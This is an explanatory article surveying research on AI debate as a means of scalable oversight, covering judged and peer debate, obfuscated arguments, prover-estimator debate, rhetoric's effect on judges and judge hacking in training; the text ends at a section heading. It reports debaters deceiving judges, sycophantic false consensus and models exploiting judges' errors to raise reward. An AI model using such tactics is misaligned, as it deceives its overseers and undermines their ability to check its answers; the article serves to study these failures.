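# How debate between AI models fails: persuasion, false agreement, and judges as strong as the debaters

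## Two kinds of debate between AI models, and what counts as failure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in reply to text, so one model can answer what another has written. When researchers have several models do this over a question, they call it debate. Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes two purposes for it. In judged debate, models argue in front of a judge who may be unable to find or check the answer alone, and who uses their arguments to decide what is right. In peer debate, which has no judge, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, in the hope that the group will do better than its members would separately.

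Both kinds of debate can fail. Rhetoric, rather than evidence, can sway a listener, debaters can agree without a good reason, and debate can add very little because the judge is already about as able as the debaters.

### Judged debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem of supervision. People can train a model by showing it how to do a task, or by marking its attempts. Neither works once the task is so hard that a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Their remedy was to have a second model point out what is wrong with the first one's answer, and to let the first reply. The game goes like this:

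1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer (the two answers may be the same).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting an error pass.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every possible destination. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving compare the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses.

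The debate is mainly a training exercise, meant to produce honest models. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the argument. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a model trained to win debates should learn to open with the truth. Irving and colleagues also wanted the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger debater might tell lies its opponent could not expose. To achieve this, they proposed having one model play both sides.

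In 2018 no model could argue well enough in ordinary language to test this, so the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the right answer won 88.9% of the time. The debaters' advantage was that they saw more of the picture than the judge, not that they reasoned better. Much of the later work also gives debaters this kind of advantage, an information gap.

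Developers now routinely train models on judgements of their responses, with or without debate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a preference model to those choices, then train the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) adds a debate to this process. A model solves a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role criticises the solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A debater can therefore raise its reward by being right, but also by judge hacking, which means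 exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm what its user states or implies, even against the facts or sound judgement. Training on human approval can produce this tendency because raters sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to one that corrects them, and the model learns from their choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. However, in the three preference datasets that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers, preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

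### Peer debate

Five years after the OpenAI proposal, Du, Li and colleagues used "debate" to mean a different procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of one model first answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' responses, with a request to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer. This step can be repeated for any number of rounds, though most of their tests used three copies and two rounds. They found that the copies almost always converged on one answer. Later versions of the protocol, such as the one in Wynn, Satija and Hadfield's *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), end with a majority vote over the last round's answers, which determines the final answer when the copies still disagree.

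In early results on a hundred arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67.0% right, a vote among three copies 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. But Du and colleagues also saw debates settle on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed. They described their models as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on instructions or human feedback.

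Many designs have followed. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by who takes part, how the participants interact and how they reach a decision. Some designs show each model only a few of the other models' answers, while others route everything through one central model.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explicitly distinguish their judge-mediated debates from peer debate, with good reason. A debater in front of a judge has an opponent and something to win, while a model in a peer debate has no side to defend and may drop its answer at any moment. Researchers also measure judged debate by the judge's accuracy and peer debate by the group's. So a finding that peers give in to one another does not show that debaters with fixed sides mislead a judge, and a weak judge's improvement after hearing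 strong debaters does not show that equally strong models can improve one another.

### What debate has to beat

A fairer baseline for peer debate than one model answering alone is a majority vote without discussion, in which the same models answer independently and the most common answer wins. The single-model comparison is the obvious one, but it credits debate with any gain that comes merely from asking several times. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats the majority vote as a debate with zero rounds, so any gain or loss in later rounds must come from the exchange.

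Judged debate needs other baselines. In the simplest, the judge answers the question unaided. In the next, the judge sees a proposed answer with no argument for or against it, which is close to how a model scores responses in ordinary RLAIF. Elasky and colleagues use both, then add a speech by the proposer (the model that gave the answer) and finally a critic, which decides for itself whether to agree. Adding one element at a time makes it possible to measure the effect of each separately.

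The proposer's speech without a critic is a form of consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In their version, one expert argues for one of two answers, which is the right one half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which an unreliable expert addresses someone who cannot check the claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, since a person usually weighs one model's answer. In the 2023 experiments, human experts argued about stories that the judges had not read, and the judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts.

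Beating consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task tested, but cautioned that consultancy is probably an easy baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Open consultancy addresses the baseline problem by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses double consultancy, in which the judge reads two one-sided cases, one for each answer. Comparing this with a real debate measures how much rebuttal contributes.

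### Three results that all get called failure

"Debate failed" can mean that accuracy fell between the start and end of the debate. It can also mean that debate did worse than a procedure that uses less compute, even if accuracy rose during the debate. Or it can mean that debate made no detectable difference, in which case the objection is to the extra compute. The figures below are percentages of correct answers in peer debates. MMLU consists of exam questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

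| Debaters and test | One model alone | Vote without discussion | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU (Wynn and colleagues) | 55.6 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| Three copies of Mistral 7B, MMLU (Wynn and colleagues) | 34.0 | 33.6 | 24.4 |
| Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, MMLU (Wynn and colleagues) | 82.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| Five copies of Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (Choi and colleagues) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
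| Three copies of GPT-3.5, GSM8K (Du and colleagues) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

With Llama, debate beat a single model by about two points and lost to the vote by about four, so the result could be reported as a success or a failure. The vote counted the answers that the models gave before the debate, so the loss means that accuracy fell during the discussion. With Mistral, debate ended well below both the single model and the vote. For GPT-4o-mini, the differences are smaller than the margins of error.

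The GPT-3.5 row favours debate, but four points on a hundred problems is about the size of the standard error, and the debating copies wrote more answers than the vote counted. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) evens out the number of answers by comparing three models debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Across 23 small models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tests that left room for improvement. Against the nine-answer vote, it showed no detectable difference on mathematics or MMLU and lost by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure and price a model's work) as the vote, so it can improve on a single answer and still not be worth running.

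Another alternative that uses less compute is self-correction, in which each model revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared it with debate on difficult arithmetic word problems and hard exam questions. They tested three small models, using teams of ten copies of the same model. In every configuration, debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

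In judged debate, the judge's opinion before the debate plays the role of the opening vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked their judges for an answer before and after each debate. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was just short of conventional statistical significance. Judged only on their final verdicts, both models would have looked competent.

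"No difference" is also ambiguous. It may mean that corrections and new mistakes cancelled out, or that models rarely changed position, as in Qian's debates on opinion questions, where they kept their initial choice in over 90% of comparisons.

### One question through both protocols

Suppose the question is a cyclist's average speed on a trip up a hill at 10 km/h and back down the same road at 30 km/h. The right answer is 15 km/h, because the slow leg takes longer. If the road is 30 kilometres long, the cyclist needs three hours up and one hour down, which makes 60 kilometres in four hours. The tempting wrong answer is 20 km/h, halfway between the two speeds.

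In a judged debate, model A argues for 15 and model B for 20, while model C sits out. The judge leans towards 20 at first, but changes its mind when A gives the example of the 30-kilometre road, because it then only has to divide 60 kilometres by 4 hours. Persuasion means any change of verdict that an argument causes, and here it leads the judge to the correct answer. If A instead offers three lines of algebra, and B replies in one confident sentence that an average is by definition the midpoint, the judge may choose 20 because B was easier to follow.

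False agreement can occur here too if the format allows the critic to agree. Suppose B proposes 20. A would have said 15 if asked alone, but it endorses B's answer, so the judge hears no objection. This kind of debate can also fail when the judge is as strong as the debaters. If the judge had already worked out that the answer is 15, a correct verdict isn't evidence that the debate helped. And if A is no better than the judge at spotting the flaw in 20, it has nothing useful to add.

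In a peer debate, all three models answer first. A and B say 15, which is correct, and C says 20, so a vote at this point would give 15. C's fluent explanation then persuades A, which leaves B in the minority, and B switches in the next round. B's switch is conformity if B moved because most of the others held that answer. It is sycophantic agreement if B adopted a peer's answer only to agree, with no reason that supports it. The transcript may read the same in both cases, and the result is a false consensus, in which all the models agree on a wrong answer. The debate did worse than the opening vote but the same as C alone.

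The harm from equal ability is harder to notice in this protocol, because every model that reads an argument is about as capable as the one that wrote it. If A, B and C are copies of one model, they are prone to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several models tend to make on the same questions. All three may make the same mistake and open with 20. None of them then has a reason to object, and both the vote and the debate return 20.

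## Whether truth has the advantage over persuasive falsehood

Judged debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues put at the centre of their 2018 proposal: in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They offered it as a hypothesis that might hold in some settings and not in others. It is easier to test in parts, because a debater with a false answer can count on losing only if four things are true:

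1. The false case contains a flaw that someone can state briefly.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The opponent gains by exposing it.
4. The judge gives the exposure more weight than the way either side presents its case.

A debate can end in the wrong verdict because the opponent cannot find the flaw in an argument or because the judge ignores it, and these two failures need different remedies. Most experiments test only one or two of the premises and hold the rest fixed, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between their results.

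### Persuasion, deception and evidence

An argument can persuade a judge without providing evidence. It provides evidence only if it contains something the judge would be less likely to hear if the answer were wrong. In the cyclist question, the example of the 30-kilometre road is evidence for 15 km/h because no correct calculation of that kind gives 20. A debater deceives when it tries to make the judge believe something it has reason to think false, so an honest mistake is not deception. A debater can deceive using only true statements, by leaving out others that matter.

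A true answer defended with a bad argument is a hard case. Suppose model A defends 15 km/h by saying that the average speed on a return trip is always half the faster speed. Half of 30 is 15, but the rule is wrong: at 10 and 40 km/h it gives 20, and the true average is 16. If the judge accepts the rule, the verdict is correct and counts as a success for debate, even though the judge has received no evidence for it. If model B points out that the rule fails at 10 and 40 km/h, its objection is brief and correct, and a careful judge may then switch to the wrong answer, 20 km/h.

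The four premises are not quite enough to make truth win, because the debater with the true answer also has to find a sound argument for it. People fail at this too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chat in which a human adviser argues for the right answer with mistaken reasoning and persuades the listener.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

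Irving and colleagues thought flaws would be brief because a debate follows a single line through the possible arguments, so even an enormous false argument can come down to one checkable point. They give the example of counting the prime numbers below some huge number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and so on until a single number is left. The judge only adds, subtracts and checks whether that last number is prime.

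This works if Bob knows which half is wrong. The mathematical results in the 2018 paper assume that he does, because they give the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played both the debaters and the judges, dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

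They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater nevertheless argues that it is prime, as follows:

1. It splits the range in which the smaller factor could lie into two halves, and claims that neither half contains a factor.
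2. One of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this from the test, but it does not know which claim to attack, so it guesses.
3. If it guesses correctly, the dishonest debater splits that half again and makes the same two claims about the pieces.
4. If it guesses wrongly even once, everything the dishonest debater says from then on is true, and the final check favours the liar.

It takes about 1,024 halvings to get down to a single number. The chance of guessing correctly every time is one in 2^1024, which is effectively zero.

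The honest debater could instead present a proof that the primality test is reliable. But then the dishonest debater can copy the honest one's objection and say that some step of the proof must be wrong, although it can't tell which. The judge sees two long arguments and the same vague objection to each. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

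Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor is weak evidence. They were more worried by the physics problems in their experiments, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, where they saw no similar explanation for the honest debater to give. A debater can follow their recipe for an obfuscated argument without knowing the truth. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever they like. The honest arguments for the physics problems were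 also long. Two of them had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and for the honest side to win a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it.

In the factoring example, the flaw can be stated briefly, since naming a factor refutes the liar, but the opponent can't find one. Some false arguments have no flaw that can be stated briefly. Barnes and Christiano saw debaters make a series of correct claims that together gave a false impression, and had to add a rule that let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Expertise is harder to deal with, because an expert may be right to be 90% sure of something after years of experience and still be unable to give an argument that a layperson can check step by step.

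*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters may not be able to write out their arguments in full, because the version a person can check may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are either small enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes.

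### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing what each debater has to find. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into parts. Bob, the estimator, never has to say where the flaw is. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find an error in his probabilities. A debate runs like this:

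1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The protocol makes a random draw with Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if the result matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists a fixed number of subclaims that together settle the question.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another (for example, that exactly one of them is false).
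5. A random draw from these probabilities produces an answer to the question. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round. Bob's probability for it stands, and the stakes go up.
7. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

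Suppose, in the RSA-2048 example, that Alice claims the number is prime. She splits the range into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives her answer a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes each subclaim 90% likely to be true. Every draw from these probabilities contains one false subclaim, which is consistent with Bob's zero, so Alice gains nothing. She then picks an interval and says that 90% is too low. If someone could check that interval, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so her average gain would be zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose the interval himself and would have lost nine times out of ten.

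Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer all of her own subclaims earns at least a certain average reward against any Bob, as long as her argument is stable. They also prove that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold down her average reward with only somewhat more computation than she uses, even if her argument is obfuscated. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

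Stability measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ times ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If the wrong ones are picked at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten claims that must all be true is more fragile. If one claim, picked at random, is false, each claim changes with probability 1/10 and the conclusion again changes for certain, so ρ is 10.

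How much training the method needs depends on how many debates it takes to find a hidden flaw. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, an opponent who attacks at random finds a single hidden flaw once in 100,000 debates. With prover-estimator debate, the corresponding number grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, which is about 1,000 for five rounds when ρ is 4. When ρ is 10, it is 100,000, so prover-estimator debate has no advantage over random attacks.

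Under the new rules, however, an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of reasoning loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish that chain from an obfuscated one. Rejecting a true answer this way is a safer mistake than letting a false one win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical steps to a proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

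The guarantee that Bob needs little extra computation also depends on there being few subclaims. The bound in the proof grows eightfold with each additional subclaim, so with ten it contains a factor of about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter, so training would have to find him another way.

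In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with real language models. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same model, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and training barely changed the smallest prover's behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the question, while the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% every time.

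Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have the right incentives and still be impossible for models to learn by ordinary training. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A prover that cannot break a question into relevant parts does not meet the theory's starting assumption, and the 8-billion-parameter run completed only 120 training steps in four days. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of rewarding it with the opposite of the prover's score. Most importantly, they used shallow debates and no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they acknowledge that obfuscation remains untested. The experiment therefore does not show whether a more capable prover could beat the estimator by obfuscation.

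### What the opponent stands to gain

The zero-sum rule rewards a debater for exposing a flaw in its opponent's argument, but poor scoring can undermine this incentive. Suppose a subclaim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge later checks the claim and favours whoever came closer. The dishonest debater then wins 98% of the time by overstating its confidence.

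Barnes and Christiano fixed this by scoring probabilities instead of counting wins. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points each of the 98 times the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points each of the two times it is false. The gains total about 2 points and the losses more than 10, so the honest debater scores higher.

An opponent also gains nothing from exposing a flaw in a statement if the other debater can then change what the statement meant. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy later. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot choose the meaning that would now help the debater. It either commits to the flawed claim or contradicts the debater.

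Even with good scoring, an opponent has a reason to look for flaws only if doing so wins more debates than the alternatives. If confident delivery wins just as often and takes less effort, training will reward it. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth.

### How much presentation moves a judge

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment tested how much of an advantage truth has when nobody argues back. People answered reasoning questions and then chatted with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. In the decisive conversation, the adviser always argued against the person's answer and was right half the time. Human advisers succeeded in 65% of cases when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded in 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 talked people into false answers about as often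 as human advisers talked them into true ones. Across the experiments, truth had an advantage only when listeners were already confident in their own answers.

An earlier experiment in the series gives some evidence that truth benefits from discussion. When a model only stated its answer, people adopted it 25% of the time if it was true and 32% if it was false. When the model could argue, the figures were 81% and 48%. So the true answers were not more plausible in themselves, and something in the conversation helped them. However, each person had an adviser that was either always right or always wrong, and the difference was not detectable in the first conversation.

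In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One copy of a model explained the true answer calmly. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, admitting no doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy, acting as judge, read both and chose one. The paper's "persuasion override rate" is the share of questions on which the judge chose the false answer.

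The researchers also wanted confident mistakes to count for more. The judge rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculate how much probability the model gives to its chosen answer over the other one. A rating of 4 becomes 0.8, so if the model's probability is 0.92, the combined confidence is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The confidence-weighted override rate is the total confidence of the wrong verdicts divided by the total confidence of all verdicts.

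Suppose a judge decides four questions and gets one wrong, with a confidence of 0.736. The plain override rate is 25%. If its confidence in each of the three correct verdicts is 0.4, the weighted rate is 0.736 / (0.736 + 1.2), or 38%. If it is 0.9, the weighted rate falls to 21%. The weighted rate is therefore higher than the plain rate when a judge is surer of its mistakes than of its correct verdicts. It does not show how sure the judge is overall, because halving every confidence figure leaves the result unchanged.

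Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and limited the answers to between 30 and 300 words. Most judges made the fewest confident mistakes at around 90 to 120 words, and above that length the results differed between models. Phi-4, one of the larger models, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to rhetoric. The true answer was always argued calmly and the false one emotionally, with no comparison in which the styles were swapped. The questions were also ones on which language models tend to repeat popular errors, so a small model might have chosen a false answer, such as that sharks cannot get cancer, even without an emotional argument for it.

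*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first of these problems by applying rhetoric to both true and false answers. Models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal, and neither was allowed to invent evidence. The researchers made one plain debate per story, then made 64 manipulated versions by rewriting one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four interventions, for 68 debates in total. Each of 369 people read one debate, without having seen the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

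| Intervention | What the rewritten side does | Shift toward that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one opening fact as the point of reference | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
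| Verbosity | Speaks at greater length and adds another reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Together the four interventions moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 points. None had a significant effect by itself, and there was no evidence that one works better than another. Each estimate is based on only about 75 people, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence against any single intervention.

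The 8.6 points are an average across the two speakers. People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when Liu and colleagues had manipulated the first speaker's case, 49.7% when they had manipulated the second speaker's, and 70.8% in the plain debates. Half the difference between the first two figures is 8.6. Compared with the plain debates, rhetoric raised the second speaker's share by 21 points and lowered the first speaker's by about 4. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this comparison is uncertain by about ten points, but rhetoric doesn't seem to have helped both speakers equally.

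Another reason for caution about the size of the effect is that Liu and colleagues screened the debates. They showed each manipulated version to six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The estimate therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. The selection is partly realistic, though, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge.

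Second, some interventions changed the argument's content as well as its style. The verbose side received an additional relevant reason and supporting facts, so a judge who moved toward it may have been responding to evidence. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect. Anchoring changed how the speaker introduced and returned to its main point. Jargon and fallacies come closest to a test of presentation alone, because they kept the plain version's evidence and order, and they had the two smallest estimated effects.

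Liu and colleagues also kept the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate, so nobody names the fallacy or translates the jargon. This isolates the judge's reaction to presentation, but the opponent in a debate is supposed to expose such tricks, and the effect might well be smaller if the opponent could respond.

Arguing for the truth gave little advantage, which may be the more worrying result. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which on average is close to guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. The gap could equally reflect other differences between the two stories in which the accusing side spoke first and the two in which it spoke second.

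Noticing the manipulation did not make people more accurate either. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say which side it favoured, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). But the favoured side was right in half of these debates, so a judge who marks down a side for its rhetoric will reject some true answers along with the false ones. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. However, the stories with clearer physical clues may have been easier, so telling judges to look for physical evidence might not help.

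### When more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), published when GPT-4 Turbo was one of the strongest models. Two models debated questions about a story that they could read and the judge could not. Each debate lasted three rounds, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without help.

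Khan and colleagues then tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. They had different debaters compete, each arguing for both right and wrong answers, and rated them by their wins, as in chess. One way they made debaters stronger was to generate several versions of a speech and keep the one that a GPT-4 judge rated most convincing. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. Greater skill also helped debaters argue for wrong answers, but it helped them more when they argued for right ones.

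This is compatible with what Liu and colleagues found. A judge's verdict depends partly on how much better the evidence is for the true answer and partly on how much better one side presents its case. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, both sides become more skilful together, so any advantage in presentation roughly cancels out. The verdict then depends mostly on the evidence, and a skilled debater is better at finding the passage that settles the question. Liu and colleagues changed only one side's presentation, so the difference in presentation did not cancel out.

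"Persuasive" also meant different things in the two experiments. In the 2024 debates it included choosing good quotations and answering the opponent, whereas the detective debates were designed to isolate rhetorical tricks. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer speeches and could change their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so they imposed strict word limits and averaged verdicts over both orders. Their result therefore describes debates in which they had already removed two known advantages of presentation.

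It also comes from a single kind of task, in which debaters could quote a story as evidence. The benefit shrank with weaker judges. Debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave GPT-3.5 no clear gain. When a human judge rejected the right answer, two thirds of the time it was because the debater defending it had chosen poor quotations. These judges were following the evidence they had been given.

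Part of truth's advantage may have come from debaters that were bad at lying. When Khan and colleagues tried other sets of questions, models on the wrong side often conceded, which makes a judge look accurate without any help from debate. They preferred questions about the stories partly because models conceded less often on them. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that human advisers won only 26% of conversations when they argued for a false answer they had rejected at the start, but 43% when they argued for one they had originally chosen.

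## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody had optimised the arguments to persuade the judge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. When the reward is a judge's verdict, the debater gradually learns to write whatever that judge accepts. A judge who copes well with ordinary arguments may then do badly with those of a trained debater.

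Suppose a judge correctly rejects 95% of wrong solutions. If a proposer writes one wrong solution, the judge has a 5% chance of accepting it. If the proposer writes twenty, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 64%. Training then rewards the proposer for the accepted solution, so it learns to write more like it.

### Rising reward without rising accuracy

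Judge hacking is when debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors. When this happens, the debaters' reward keeps rising while the judge's accuracy stays flat or falls. To detect it, researchers need tasks with known answers, which they hide from the judge and don't use to compute the reward.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics without any debate. The model judged its own solutions and was rewarded for the ones it accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by suppressing its written reasoning. The share of solutions accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two did not grow when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so learning to exploit the judge can do the most damage on questions that the model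 usually gets wrong.

The errors can be simple. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against judges that stayed fixed. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge nearly five times its size accepted the answer. In the worst cases, the judge came to accept nearly every answer. One model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while its judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100%.

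Acceptance rates reveal a judge that has become too lenient, but a critic can also hack a judge into being too severe. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong. If TP is the number of correct solutions accepted, FN correct solutions rejected, FP wrong solutions accepted and TN wrong solutions rejected, then

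MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The invented counts below are for a judge that sees 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 69% | 87% | 0.69 |
| After the proposer hacks the judge | 69 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 93% | 75% | 0.33 |
| After the critic hacks the judge | 28 | 42 | 1 | 29 | 29% | 57% | 0.37 |

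The acceptance rate rises in one kind of hacking and falls in the other, but the MCC falls by about half in both. The MCC is also harder to inflate than accuracy. A judge that accepted all 100 solutions would be right 70% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information and its MCC would be 0 by convention.

### The first successful debate training

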